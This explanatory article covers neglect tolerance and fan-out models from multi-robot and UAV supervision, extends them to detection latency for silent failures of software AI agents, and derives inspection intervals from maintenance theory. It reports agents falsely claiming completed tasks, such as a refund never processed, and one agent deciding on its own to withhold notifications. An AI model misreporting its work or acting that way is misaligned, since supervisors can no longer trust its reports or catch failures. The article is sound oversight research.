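# Failure detection latency and how long AI agents can safely be left unattended

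## What is neglect tolerance, and what does it assume about failures?

Neglect tolerance measures how well a robot keeps working while nobody attends to it. The term comes from the field of human-robot interaction, where it is mainly used to estimate how many robots one person can run at once. A robot that can go ten minutes without help leaves its operator more time for other robots or other work than one that needs a new instruction every ten seconds. The same question now comes up with AI agents, which are software systems built on a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that carry out a task over many steps with little human input. A developer may run several agents at once and has to decide how long each can go unchecked.

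### The neglect curve

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines task effectiveness, which can be any measure of how well the job is going. Overall effectiveness is best measured once the task is over, but an operator in the middle of a task needs a more immediate measure. The paper therefore also defines current effectiveness, which is how well the robot is doing right now. For a robot driving to a target, that might be how fast it is approaching the target.

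The neglect curve slopes downward. It plots a robot's current effectiveness against the time since the operator last paid attention to it. Someone has to choose a threshold, the lowest effectiveness they will accept. Neglect time (NT) is the expected time the robot can go unattended before its performance falls below that threshold.

Olsen and Goodrich illustrate this with a very simple robot in a field of trees and rocks. It drives along a compass heading until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. On any single run, its neglect curve stays at full speed and then drops straight to zero. The curve slopes smoothly only when averaged over many runs in which the distance to the next obstacle varies. Neglect time is therefore an average, and a particular robot may stop well before it. It also depends on the surroundings as much as on the robot, since denser obstacles shorten it, while a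 bigger field with the same density does not change it. One reason Olsen and Goodrich give for not pursuing neglect time on its own is that driving the robot more slowly towards the same tree lengthens it without improving anything.

### From neglect time to a number of robots

The other quantity is interaction time (IT), the expected time a person needs to bring the robot back to good performance. Typing or steering is usually a small part of it. The operator also has to choose which robot to help, work out its situation, and plan what it should do next before giving the command. Because nobody can directly observe when a person is thinking about a robot, Olsen and Goodrich use a unitless substitute, "interaction effort", in their formulas. Later papers use interaction time instead.

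From the two quantities they derive robot attention demand (RAD), the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up:

RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

Fan-out (FO), the number of robots one person can run at once, is the inverse:

FO = 1 / RAD = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a robot runs acceptably for six minutes after each two-minute visit from its operator. Its attention demand is 2/8, or a quarter of the operator's time. Fan-out is 6/2 + 1 = 4, because the operator can work on robot A from minute 0 to minute 2, give B, C and D two minutes each, and return to A at minute 8, six minutes after leaving it. With a fifth robot, the operator returns to A at minute 10, so every robot spends two minutes out of every ten below the threshold.

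This is an upper bound, and Olsen and Goodrich expect real teams to fall short of it. Interaction time grows with team size because the operator has more robots to choose between and more situations to remember. The task can also run out of room for more robots while the operator could still manage more.

### Neglect tolerance as a pair of times

The formula's accuracy depends on its two inputs, neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define neglect tolerance as the pair (NT, IT), because both times determine how a robot can fit into a person's other work. Both depend on the chosen performance threshold, and a stricter threshold shortens neglect time, so the person must attend to the robot more often. They base the threshold on average performance, but mention that a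 designer could instead require, for example, 90% confidence that the robot will not fail.

To obtain the pair, they ran an experiment with 40 students and simulated robots in mazes. Each student worked with a robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button to leave it. The software blocked access to the robot for a randomly chosen period, up to a minute depending on the type of control, and gave the student a second robot or two-digit arithmetic to work on. When the period ended, the first robot became the student's next task, unless the student was busy with the other one. Meanwhile, the software recorded the robot's progress along the shortest route to its goal, as a fraction of the progress it could have made at top speed.

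This produced one curve for performance under neglect and another for recovery during interaction. After 30 seconds alone, robots following a scripted series of waypoints were still expected to work at about 40% of capacity, while robots that were steered by joystick or took one instruction per intersection had fallen to zero or close to it. A smaller study, with eight users and a real robot in a condemned building, gave a less one-sided result. The robot performed better with one instruction per intersection than with a script while it had a user's attention, but it lost performance faster without it. Performance with the script suffered because the robot tracked its own position imprecisely, so waypoints on the map did not always match the right places in the building.

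Crandall and colleagues also tested whether measurements of single robots could predict a team's performance. They measured neglect tolerance with 13 people, then had 24 others run teams of three robots. Predicted and actual completion times were close in simple mazes, although the researchers say the data are not statistically significant. In complex mazes, the teams with simpler controls finished much sooner than predicted because their operators posted robots in different regions and ignored any robot with no goal nearby. The ranking of the teams was almost exactly as predicted, which is probably the more useful result for a designer.

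### Two ways of timing neglect

Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways to measure neglect time. One is to put a robot at a random place with a random goal, leave it alone, and time how long its performance stays above the threshold. The result depends only on the robot and the task. The other is to watch real use and time from one instruction until either performance drops below the threshold or the operator gives a new instruction. This result also depends on the operator, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its measured neglect time.

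*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) reports that the first method consistently gave values too large to fit what people did. Videotapes showed why: operators regularly saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it early. They also gave robots shorter tasks than the robots could have managed, because they did not trust the robots with the details. The method also did not account for how much of a robot's activity overlapped with the operator's attention.

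Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), the average time from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They relate it to neglect time through the overlap O, the share of interaction time during which the robot is also working:

AT = O × IT + NT, and FO = AT / IT

The formula reduces to NT/IT + 1 if the robot works throughout the interaction (O = 1), and to NT/IT if it stands idle while the operator deals with it (O = 0). In the example above, if the four robots stand idle during the operator's visits, each works for six minutes in every eight, so an average of three are working at any time.

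Their test was a set of races with cash prizes, in which eight people each had 18 simulated robots to search a maze. When obstacles covered 35% of the maze, an average of 1.46 robots were active at a time if the robots halted at any obstacle, and 5.11 if they could plan a path around what they sensed nearby. When obstacles covered 22%, the average for the path-planning robots rose to 9.09. The implied interaction effort did not differ significantly between robot types at either obstacle density. The equation predicts this for robots with identical controls, though the prediction held less well in a later test on a smaller screen.

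The second method also has a weakness. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings used a version of it on teams of two to eight robots. Measured neglect time rose steeply with team size, although the robots were the same. Operators with few robots kept adjusting their paths, which shortened the neglect periods, while those with many robots left them alone and also sent them on longer trips. A long neglect time in such data may mean that the robot was doing well, or only that the operator hadn't got to it yet.

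### The assumption about failures

None of these formulas has a term for the time between a drop in performance and its discovery. In the worked example, the operator returns to robot A at minute 8, sees what it needs, and has it running properly two minutes later. The arithmetic holds only if the operator learns of each drop when it happens and goes to the robot at once, or returns on schedule and then sees anything that has gone wrong. Crandall and colleagues write that "once the neglect time is exhausted, the human must interact with the robot again", but their model does not include how the human would know this. In their experiment, the operator did not need to know, because the software handed the robot back when the assigned period ended. The model allows for a short switching interval in which performance keeps falling while the operator takes in the robot's situation, but that interval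 starts when the operator turns to the robot, which may be long after performance began to drop.

This was a reasonable simplification for the robots they had in mind, because an operator can see when a robot has halted at a rock. Olsen and Wood could count any moving robot as effective, because their interface ensured that a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal, and their simulated robots never crashed. They concede that more intelligent robots can get into deadlocks that "cannot always be detected". Crandall and Cummings gave their operators warning indicators for robots that needed input, and their system treated any robot without a warning as progressing satisfactorily. Later versions of the fan-out formula add wait times, when a robot is in a degraded state until the operator attends to it.

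Olsen and Goodrich had already noted a problem with this in 2003. They write that a robot can be closing rapidly on its target while heading into a cul-de-sac that it will have to back out of. Its current effectiveness is excellent, but it is making negative progress on the task as a whole. The neglect curve stays high until the robot reaches the end of the cul-de-sac, so the robot crosses the threshold only some time after the mistake.

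They treat this mainly as a problem of measurement. Their users often spotted the cul-de-sac before the robot detected any problem, so timing the robot alone gave the wrong answer, and timing real use gave a better one. But this remedy depends on the operator watching the robot, and neglect is meant to let the operator look elsewhere. Olsen and Wood note that a robot being watched is active but not neglected. If the operator is busy with three other robots, nobody sees the robot turn into the cul-de-sac, and the operator has to rely on the timing of the robot alone, which looked too optimistic in the laboratory.

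The cul-de-sac is an example of a silent failure, one that sends the supervisor no signal to look. (Engineers of fault-tolerant computers often use the term more narrowly, for a system that stops producing any output, which a supervisor who expects regular output might notice quite quickly.) The detection latency (L) is the time from the onset of a failure to the moment the supervisor recognises it. If the robot turns into the dead end at minute 3, halts against the rocks at minute 5, and the operator notices at minute 6, then L is three minutes. The failure was silent for the first two of those minutes, and the operator got a signal only because the rocks stopped the robot. The original fan-out formula in effect sets L to zero.

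Software agents strain the assumption much more, because often nothing exposes their failures. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and processed a $686 refund, when the database has no record of either. This is false success, a silent failure in which the agent claims to have completed a task but the system's state shows otherwise. It made up between 3% and about three quarters of failures in the settings Advani examined. A crash, a refusal or a handoff to a human would give the supervisor a reason to look. Scheduled checks may not help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about as confident on tasks where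 they caught few defects as on tasks where they caught many. Some tool designers have begun to allow for this. *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for supervising several coding agents at once, has cues that distinguish an agent's report that it has finished from the developer's acceptance of the work. Timing such an agent until it reports that it has finished measures the length of the run, which may be much longer than the time it spent doing the task correctly.

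## What did multi-robot research find when operators missed a failure?

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, extended the fan-out formula to cover failures that the operator is slow to deal with or does not notice. They worked with unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), which fly themselves most of the time but need a person for some decisions. An aircraft that does not get the help it needs continues in a degraded state, and they worried that a long enough wait could lead to a system failure.

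In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) likewise conclude that the original formula needs a term for waiting because its assumption of immediate help cannot hold.

### Why an aircraft waits

Cummings and Mitchell classify an aircraft's waits by their cause. In an interaction wait, the operator is attending to the aircraft but still working out what to tell it. In a queue wait, the operator is busy with another aircraft. An aircraft may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next, and does not realise that the aircraft needs help. This can happen when operators have too many demands competing for their attention, or when they have too little to do and become bored or complacent.

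Such an unnoticed wait is close to detection latency (L), but it can start later. If an engine fails, the aircraft needs help at once, so both start at that moment. If a navigation system slowly degrades, L starts when the degradation begins, but the unnoticed wait starts only when performance drops below the accepted threshold. Unnoticed waits can therefore understate L for gradual failures.

The revised formula adds the queue waits and the unnoticed waits together as wait time (WT):

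FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The interaction wait does not appear separately because interaction time (IT) already includes it. The three times have to cover the same period, such as one full cycle of neglect and attention. Cummings and Mitchell put wait time (WT) next to IT because they see a wait as time that should have gone into the interaction, so waiting in effect lengthens the interaction.

### The experiment with four aircraft

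The experiment had 12 participants, nine of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated UAVs that attacked targets on a schedule. The UAVs followed their planned routes automatically. Participants had to reroute them when threats appeared or moved, keep them on schedule and, in most conditions, arm and fire the weapons. None had operated UAVs in service, but nine had some piloting experience, and all trained for at least 90 minutes. Each then completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

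Three people worked at each of four levels of automation:

- **Manual:** the operator got the schedule as a table of text.
- **Passive:** the same information appeared as a colour-coded timeline.
- **Active:** the software also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and recommended changes to the schedule.
- **Superactive:** the software gave no recommendations, but armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

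The software timed each kind of wait from mouse clicks and time stamps.

| Wait | When it counted | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting an aircraft in a degraded state to sending it a solution | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| Queue | Several aircraft needed help at once, and the operator went straight from one to the next | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| Unnoticed | An aircraft needed help and the operator was not doing anything | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

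These are probably totals for a session, not the lengths of single waits, because Cummings and Mitchell describe waits as accumulating and seem to have tested one value per person per session. If so, the average operator spent more than four minutes of a 30-minute session doing nothing while an aircraft needed help. The times varied widely, with a standard deviation almost as large as the mean. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, to fit a strike lasting hours into half an hour, so it is risky to apply these times to real operations.

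Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the session with seven events and 72% in the session with 13. Shortening the queue or helping operators decide faster would therefore have affected less than half of the waiting.

The failures that operators missed were visible on their screens. In typical cases, an operator forgot to arm and fire, which left a UAV circling for no reason, or failed to redirect one before it flew into a threat area. The map showed the aircraft and the threat areas in real time.

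More automation did not reliably help. In the busier session, people at the active level had significantly more unnoticed waiting than people at the superactive level. Cummings and Mitchell had expected few unnoticed waits at the passive and active levels, where operators deal with the aircraft continually. But operators at the active level became absorbed in the software's recommendations. They kept requesting new target times to perfect the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

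With three people per level, one or two easily distracted participants could produce a difference like that. Over both sessions, automation had no statistically significant effect on unnoticed waiting (p = 0.144), but an experiment this small could easily have missed a real effect. Cummings and Mitchell warn that the low number of participants limits how far the results generalise. The evidence for an effect of workload is stronger, because all 12 people did both sessions and unnoticed waiting was clearly higher in the busier one (p = 0.001).

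### What the timing left out

The software counted an unnoticed wait only while the operator was idle, so it probably missed some of the waiting. Suppose aircraft B gets into trouble just as the operator starts three minutes of work on aircraft A, and the operator then does nothing for a minute before noticing B. Under the published definitions, only the last minute counts as unnoticed. The first three minutes do not count as a queue wait either, because the operator did not go straight from A to B.

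There may also be an error in the other direction, because an operator who isn't clicking may have seen the problem and be thinking about it. Cummings and Mitchell concede that they could not tell when an operator was reorienting from one aircraft to another, and this looks like inactivity in a log of mouse clicks. It is hard to say which error is larger.

Both concern how long the operator took to respond. The researchers had a record of when each problem began, because they ran the simulation and could look up the state of every aircraft at any moment. People supervising software agents have no such record. In Advani's airline example, someone would have to compare the agent's message with the database to discover the failure, and then work out when it began. The average would leave out any failure that nobody found.

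### What the revised formula limits

Cummings and Mitchell compared the two formulas' predictions using data from the busier session. Adding wait times lowered the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The smallest drop, 36%, was at the superactive level, where the software handled the firing and operators had the least to do.

The percentages compare two calculations on the same data, and the revised formula must give a smaller number whenever there is any waiting. They do not measure a loss of capacity, because everyone supervised four aircraft and the experiment could not show how many they could have managed.

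Adding the wait to the interaction time has a more basic problem, because an aircraft that waits unnoticed loses performance but takes up none of the operator's time. The robot from the earlier example works for six minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. If the operator takes an average of four minutes to notice that it has stopped, the original formula still gives a fan-out of 4, while the revised one gives 6/(2 + 4) + 1 = 2. Yet each robot now takes up less of the operator's time, two minutes in every 12 instead of two in every eight. On workload alone, the operator could look after 12/2 = 6 robots, although each would be out of action and unattended for a third of the time.

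To see what the 2 stands for, it helps to rewrite the revised formula:

FO = (NT + IT + WT) / (IT + WT)

This is the length of the whole cycle divided by the part of it in which the robot needs the operator. It gives the team size at which, on average, one robot needs the operator at any moment. If robots never have to wait, that robot is always the one receiving attention, so the operator is fully occupied and the formula limits workload. If robots can wait unnoticed, the operator may not be attending to the robot in need. With two robots in this example, the operator is busy for only four minutes in every 12. The formula then limits how much unattended failure is acceptable, and Cummings and Mitchell give no reason why that limit should be an average of one robot in need. It might be far too lax for armed aircraft and needlessly strict for robots fetching objects.

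Setting the two limits separately would be clearer. For workload, Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, 70% of a 12-minute cycle is 8.4 minutes, enough for four robots. A designer cannot tell from these times whether it is acceptable for each of the four to stand broken and unattended for a third of the time, because that depends on the consequences of leaving a robot broken.

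While a robot waits in the queue, the operator is busy with another robot, whose interaction time already includes those minutes. Queue waits also depend on team size, which the formula is supposed to predict. If the operator visits the robots in strict rotation and notices every stop immediately, a team of four never has to queue and the formula gives 4. In a team of five, each robot queues for two minutes per cycle, and counting that wait changes the result to 6/(2 + 2) + 1 = 2.5 for the same robots and operator.

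### Predictions against observed teams

Crandall and Cummings tested the revised formula while the paper by Cummings and Mitchell was still in press. Twelve people ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that removed objects from a maze. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out. Teams of four to six robots scored highest.

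The original formula predicted poorly here. Measured neglect time rose almost in a straight line with the size of the team that supplied the data, so the formula's prediction did too, and it reached the right range only with data from teams of six or eight. The revised formula gave fairly similar predictions from every team size because the wait times offset the variation in neglect time. In practice, the dependence on team size affected its predictions less than the rotation example suggests.

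But the predictions were too low. Cummings and Mitchell had offered the revised formula as an upper limit, and the teams that did best were larger than it allowed. One likely explanation is that an additional robot can raise the score even if it spends some of its time waiting, which the formula doesn't account for. Nehme and Cummings make a related objection, that neither formula links the number of vehicles to how well the whole system performs. They describe an approach that adds the cost of missed targets to the cost of operating the aircraft and looks for the range of team sizes with the lowest total.

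### Attention on the wrong robot

An operator can also respond promptly but to the wrong robot. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot the operator should have chosen at each point, and compared those estimates with the actual choices. The share of good choices fell as the robot teams grew.

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) looked more closely at where operators directed their attention in a similar eight-minute task. Sixteen people sent robots into a building to fetch tokens and had to get them out before time ran out. Operators collected the most tokens with about six robots, but they kept losing more robots as team size grew. Those with eight robots could have avoided the drop in tokens by leaving two outside. Three people did this, but most did not. With eight robots, the average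 operator sent more than six into the building in the first minute, then spent much of the last minute ordering robots out before they had picked anything up, and some robots did not get out in time.

The interface showed a visual alert when a robot had no task, needed help with a token or, in the last minute, was in danger of being left behind. But by the last minute, the operators didn't have enough time to rescue all the robots that needed it. The decision that caused the losses came at the start, when there was no problem to alert them to.

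Crandall and colleagues then used a model of the team to compute where the operator's attention should go, and tested ways of telling the operator. They concluded that operators should use such predictions as guidance and not have to follow them, because small changes in the situation could make the model much less accurate. This is a reason for a supervisor of AI agents to treat a computed ranking of which agent to check next as advice.

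### How long the operator thinks the robot can manage

Crandall and Cummings mention that people lost robots in the maze partly because they misjudged how fast the robots moved and underestimated how long it would take to help one pick up an object. An operator with wrong expectations like these may know exactly what a robot was doing a minute ago and still return to it too late.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) add the person's expectation to the fan-out formula. Their co-author Michael Goodrich also co-wrote the 2003 paper that introduced the original formula. They argue that the concept of neglect time conflates how long the robot can work by itself with how long the person estimates it can. The robot's ability sets the potential fan-out, which is an upper bound. The larger the gap between estimate and ability, the further a team's actual fan-out falls below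 that bound. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated the fan-out people achieved, and the new model was more accurate.

The effect of a wrong estimate depends on its direction. In the earlier team of four robots, an average of three are working at any time if each stands idle during the operator's visit. If the operator believes that the robots can work alone for nine minutes instead of six, each robot works for six minutes in every 11, and the average falls to 2.2. The operator now has three free minutes in every 11, which look like room for a fifth robot. Adding one would raise the average to 2.7, but every robot would still stand idle and unattended for three minutes per cycle. That may be tolerable if a stopped robot does no harm, but if the robots are UAVs circling in a threat area, adding one exposes another aircraft to the same mistake.

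If the operator instead believes the robots can work alone for only three minutes, the waits disappear but the visits become too frequent. Each robot takes up two minutes of the operator's time out of every five, so the operator can look after only two and a half robots. An overcautious operator will notice the problem because they never have time to spare, but an operator who trusts the robots too much gets no such warning from their workload.

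In *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (2025), Perkins, Sevil and Johnson describe two computer games they built to study these questions. In both, as in an escape room, the player directs a team of robots to find keys and open locks before time runs out. In the first version, the player estimates how long each robot will work independently and then leaves it. The player cannot watch the robots continuously. The overview shows a countdown and a projected path for each robot, both based on the player's estimate, so if the estimate is too long, the overview presumably shows the robot still moving after it has stopped.

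The games also account for early interruptions, which would otherwise shorten the measured neglect time. In the second version, which introduces obstacles and traffic, the researchers add the time the robot would still have needed to complete its projected path. This added time is an estimate, because it assumes traffic would not force the robot onto another route.

A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), reports a test in a new domain with more uncertainty about the surroundings and the robots' behaviour. The new model was again more accurate than the two older ones, and after a correction for measurement error, only its predictions stayed within a bound. Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), covers three experiments and concludes that team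 size depends on the match between what robots can do and how people distribute their attention, not on autonomy alone. It also finds that people need to command robots in groups to run large teams, which makes any single robot harder to observe and direct. The research group that proposed the model also ran these tests, so independent confirmation would be useful.

The escape-room games count any activity by a robot as acceptable performance, even carrying the wrong key to a door. In some trials of the second version, the robot also messages the player when there is a key error, so the mistake does not stay hidden for long. The operator's wrong estimate also lasts only until the next visit, when the operator can see that the robot has stopped. A supervisor who returns to Advani's airline agent on time, however, finds a message confirming a refund that was never paid, and may leave with more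 confidence in the agent than before.

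## How should neglect tolerance be redefined when a failure is invisible?

When a supervisor notices failures late, the measured neglect time gets longer. Suppose an agent stops doing its task correctly after 20 minutes but keeps reporting progress, and the user notices at 80 minutes. If neglect time is measured by the agent's apparent performance, it will be recorded as 80 minutes. If the user then needs 10 minutes to fix the problem, the fan-out formula gives 80/10 + 1 = 9 agents. With the true neglect time of 20 minutes, it gives 20/10 + 1 = 3.

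The recorded time is the true neglect time plus the detection latency (L), which is 60 minutes here. Every ten minutes of delay therefore adds one agent to the calculated fan-out. If a user could see even less of the agent's work, they might not notice the failure until 140 minutes. The formula would then give a fan-out of 15 agents, so the agent would look more autonomous only because the user had a worse view of its work.

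### Where the error comes in

The original papers leave room for this error. Crandall and colleagues formally define neglect time by a performance threshold, but when they explain their diagram, they describe it as the time until the operator turns back to the robot and its performance climbs again. The two descriptions agree in their model because the operator returns before the robot's performance falls below the threshold. When a failure is silent, the two differ by L.

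Olsen and Goodrich's method of timing real use has the same weakness. If nobody can see performance drop, the timing continues until the user's next instruction, so the measured time is too long. Distrustful users cause the opposite error. Activity time, which Olsen and Wood prefer, has the same problem as timing real use, because someone has to distinguish real progress from apparent progress.

Measuring fan-out directly, as Olsen and Goodrich suggest, might not expose the mistake. Their method is to give a user more robots than they can handle and count at intervals how many are above the threshold. If the user in the example takes on nine agents, visits each for ten minutes in turn, and recognises each failure on arrival, each agent works correctly for 20 minutes in every 90. At any moment, on average, two agents are working correctly, six have failed unnoticed and one has the user's attention.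 A count based on the agents' own status reports would show eight at work, which would seem to confirm the formula.

Three agents would have produced just as much correct work, because each would work for 20 minutes in every 30, which again makes an average of two working at once. The other six agents add only undiscovered failures.

Whether a failure inflates neglect time depends on what the user expects to see. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test of agents over weeks of replayed events, describes an agent that had to produce a daily digest. In one run, it worked normally for the first week and then slept for three. A user who expected a digest every morning would probably have noticed on the eighth day, so the measured neglect time would have been about right. In another run, an agent decided by itself to wait for more comments before notifying anyone, and notifications went missing. Missing notifications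 are much harder to notice, because the user also sees nothing when there is nothing to report.

Some agents in *ReLiveGym* also started with a poor strategy and kept to it. Such an agent has a true neglect time of zero, but its performance never drops, so a supervisor watching for a decline will not find one.

### Adding the delay as a wait

One fix is to keep neglect time and count the delay separately, as Cummings and Mitchell did for unmanned aircraft. In the example, their formula gives 20/(10 + 60) + 1, or about 1.3 agents. At least the answer now falls as the delay grows, as it should.

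This approach requires knowing when each failure began, because the 20-minute and 60-minute figures both depend on that. It also keeps their formula's limit of one agent needing help on average, no matter how much harm that agent might be doing.

The bigger difficulty for a supervisor is that the formula needs the delay as an input, and the delay depends on how often the user checks the agent. If the user had checked every ten minutes and recognised any failure present, the average delay would have been about five minutes instead of 60, and the formula would have given 20/(10 + 5) + 1, or 2.3. Supervisors mostly want to know how often to check, but they would have to decide that before they could use the revised formula.

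### Separating the agent's ability from the supervisor's belief

Another fix is to separate the robot's ability from the person's estimate of it, as Perkins and colleagues do. In the example, the agent's ability is 20 minutes, and if the user came back when they expected the agent to need help, their estimate was 80 minutes. This removes the inflation because the user's return time is no longer treated as a measure of the agent.

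This redefinition requires measuring the agent's ability independently of the supervisor, for example with a test in which the experimenters know the right answer at every point. It also requires the supervisor's estimate of that ability, which is easier to get because the experimenters can ask for it.

It is a good explanation of why supervisors return too late, but correcting their belief would not be enough. Suppose the agent runs correctly for 20 minutes on average and is equally likely to fail in any minute. If a user who knows this returns after 20 minutes, the agent will already have failed on 63% of visits. On average, it will have spent 7.4 of the 20 minutes in failure. The average is still useful for planning when a robot stops at a rock, because the operator can see an early stop and respond. When the failure is silent, the user needs to return well before the average time to failure.

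### Setting a safe neglect interval

Another approach is to determine how often someone must check the agent, rather than when it will need help. The safe neglect interval is then the longest time between checks that keeps the expected loss from undiscovered failures within a stated limit. The derivation below applies ordinary maintenance theory to software agents, using invented numbers for illustration. It is not a published result about such agents.

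Let someone inspect the agent every T minutes, and let each inspection reveal a failure that is present with probability q, independently of earlier inspections. A failure can begin at any point between two inspections, so the next one comes T/2 later on average. If each inspection succeeds with probability q, it takes an average of 1/q inspections to find the failure, which is 1/q − 1 more than the first. Each of those adds another T:

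L = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

With perfect checks, the mean detection latency is half the interval between checks. If each check has only a probability q = 0.5 of catching the failure, the mean rises to one and a half intervals, and with q = 0.25 it is three and a half.

Now let M be the mean time from a correct start to a failure. The agent works correctly for M on average, fails, and stays in undiscovered failure for L until someone finds it and restarts it. Leaving out the repair itself, the share of time it spends in undiscovered failure is

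L / (M + L)

Suppose an agent runs correctly for M = 20 hours on average and the limit is 5%. The mean latency can then be at most 20 × 0.05/0.95 hours, or 63 minutes. The longest allowed check interval is this latency divided by (1/q − 1/2), which gives 126 minutes if checks are perfect, 42 minutes if q = 0.5, and 18 minutes if q = 0.25.

Halving the sensitivity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the interval by two thirds, because a missed failure goes undetected for another full interval. The interval is also proportional to M. The agent from the opening example, with a mean of 20 minutes, would need a perfect check about every two minutes to meet the same limit, so in practice nobody could leave it unattended.

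The calculation needs M, q and the limit. Overestimating M can inflate the neglect time again. If someone estimates M from when the agent appears to fail and gets 40 hours instead of 20, they will double the interval between checks. With perfect checks, the agent will then spend 9.5% of its time in undiscovered failure while everyone believes the figure is 5%. Neither M nor q can be estimated from the supervisor's own list of failures alone, because that list omits the failures the supervisor missed.

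The weakest assumption is probably that checks are independent. Suppose half of all failures are easy to find, with a 0.9 probability of detection per check, and the other half are hard, with a probability of 0.1. The average sensitivity is 0.5, so the formula allows a check every 42 minutes and predicts a mean latency of 63 minutes. But a hard failure takes an average of ten checks to find, so the true mean latency is about 213 minutes, and the share of time in undiscovered failure is 15%. If no check can find the hard failures, they last until something else reveals them.

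This seems likely to happen often with software agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, some participants ran tests that didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a defect. They would probably have missed it again if they had rerun the same tests an hour later. A supervisor who wants to detect failures sooner may therefore gain more from a different check than from repeating the old one sooner.

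### How maintenance engineers handle hidden failures

Aircraft engineers faced a version of this problem long before anyone supervised software agents. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report by two United Airlines maintenance specialists for the US Department of Defense, prescribes failure-finding tasks for functions whose failure the operating crew would not notice during normal duties. These tasks are scheduled inspections for failures that have already happened.

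*Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, by Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues, cites an estimate that up to 40% of the ways a complex industrial system can fail are hidden, and that up to a third of the tasks in a thorough maintenance programme are failure-finding tasks.

Nowlan and Heap give the example of an item with a mean time between failures of 2,000 hours and an inspection every 500. If the risk of failure is constant, an item that works at one inspection has a 0.78 probability of still working at the next. They average this with the starting probability of 1 to get an availability of 0.89, the probability that the item will work when someone needs it. This matches the illustration above, where L is 250 hours with perfect checks and the item is therefore unavailable 250/(2,000 + 250), or 11%, of the time.

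They also suggest ways to set a limit. If a failure poses no safety risk, engineers often aim for 95% availability, which allows the 5% unavailability used above. Alternatively, they can weigh the economic consequences of a failure against the cost of inspections. Some functions are too important for either method. For example, crews test an aircraft's engine fire-warning system before every flight.

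But a 5% limit copied from maintenance practice could be far too lax for a working agent. A hidden failure in a backup does harm only if something else also goes wrong. Lienhardt and colleagues give the example of a standby radio, which matters only when the active radio fails. If the standby is dead 5% of the time and the crew needs it on one flight in a thousand, they will be without a radio on about one flight in 20,000. An agent that handles customers all day is always in use, so if it is failing 5% of the time, about one hour in 20 of its work is wrong.

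#### The cost of looking

Shorter intervals always reduce undiscovered failure, but checks take time. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the interval that minimises the total time a standby component is unavailable from undiscovered failures and tests. Ignoring repairs, that interval is √(2tM), where t is the length of a test. If a perfect check takes five minutes and the agent has to pause for it, the best interval for an agent with M = 20 hours is about 110 minutes, which is within the 126 minutes allowed by the 5% limit.

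With q = 0.25, the limit requires a check every 18 minutes. If each check takes five minutes, checking would stop the agent for more than a quarter of the time and take up the same share of the supervisor's time. Improving the check or making the failure visible then makes more sense than checking more often. Nowlan and Heap note that instruments can usually make a hidden function evident to the crew, so it no longer needs a separate inspection.

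Lienhardt and colleagues combine the two considerations by choosing the interval with the lowest maintenance cost among those that keep the probability of an unscheduled repair acceptably low. A company that supervises agents could likewise minimize the combined cost of checks and failures, while setting a separate limit for failures it will not accept regardless of the savings.

#### Starting without data

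A newly deployed agent, like new equipment, has no failure record. Nowlan and Heap advise assuming a failure rate on the high side. For emergency equipment that crews replace at fixed intervals, they suggest testing the old items and using the results to lengthen or shorten the interval. This works because the test is decisive. For example, an inspector can blow smoke at a smoke detector and listen for the alarm.

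Clean results from a weak check provide much less evidence that the agent is working. If q = 0.25, three out of four inspections of a failed agent will find nothing wrong. A supervisor who lengthens the interval between inspections after every clean result will soon be relying on the same false appearance that inflated neglect time.

The assumption of a constant risk may also be wrong for agents. Nowlan and Heap note that this assumption is conservative if an item does not become more likely to fail with age. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that long-lived agents can degrade after deployment, even though the underlying model stays the same, because the contents of their memory drift from one session to the next. Well-formed replies can make the decline hard to notice. A check interval based on such an agent's first weeks could be too long a few months later.

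#### Failures that eventually show

Many silent failures eventually come to light on their own. The customer in Advani's example will presumably look for the refund at some point. Maintenance engineers have a model for this, which Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* traces to Christer's 1976 work on building maintenance. In the model, a defect appears and, after a period called the delay time, causes a failure that everyone can see. An inspection during the delay time can find the defect and prevent the failure.

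Wang contrasts this with an older model by Barlow and Proschan (1965), in which a failure stays hidden until the next inspection. He thinks the older model suits equipment such as fire extinguishers, but that most machines would stop when they failed and their operators would notice. Software agents can produce either kind of failure. An agent's faulty program may crash a week later, while a wrong number in a report may never be noticed.

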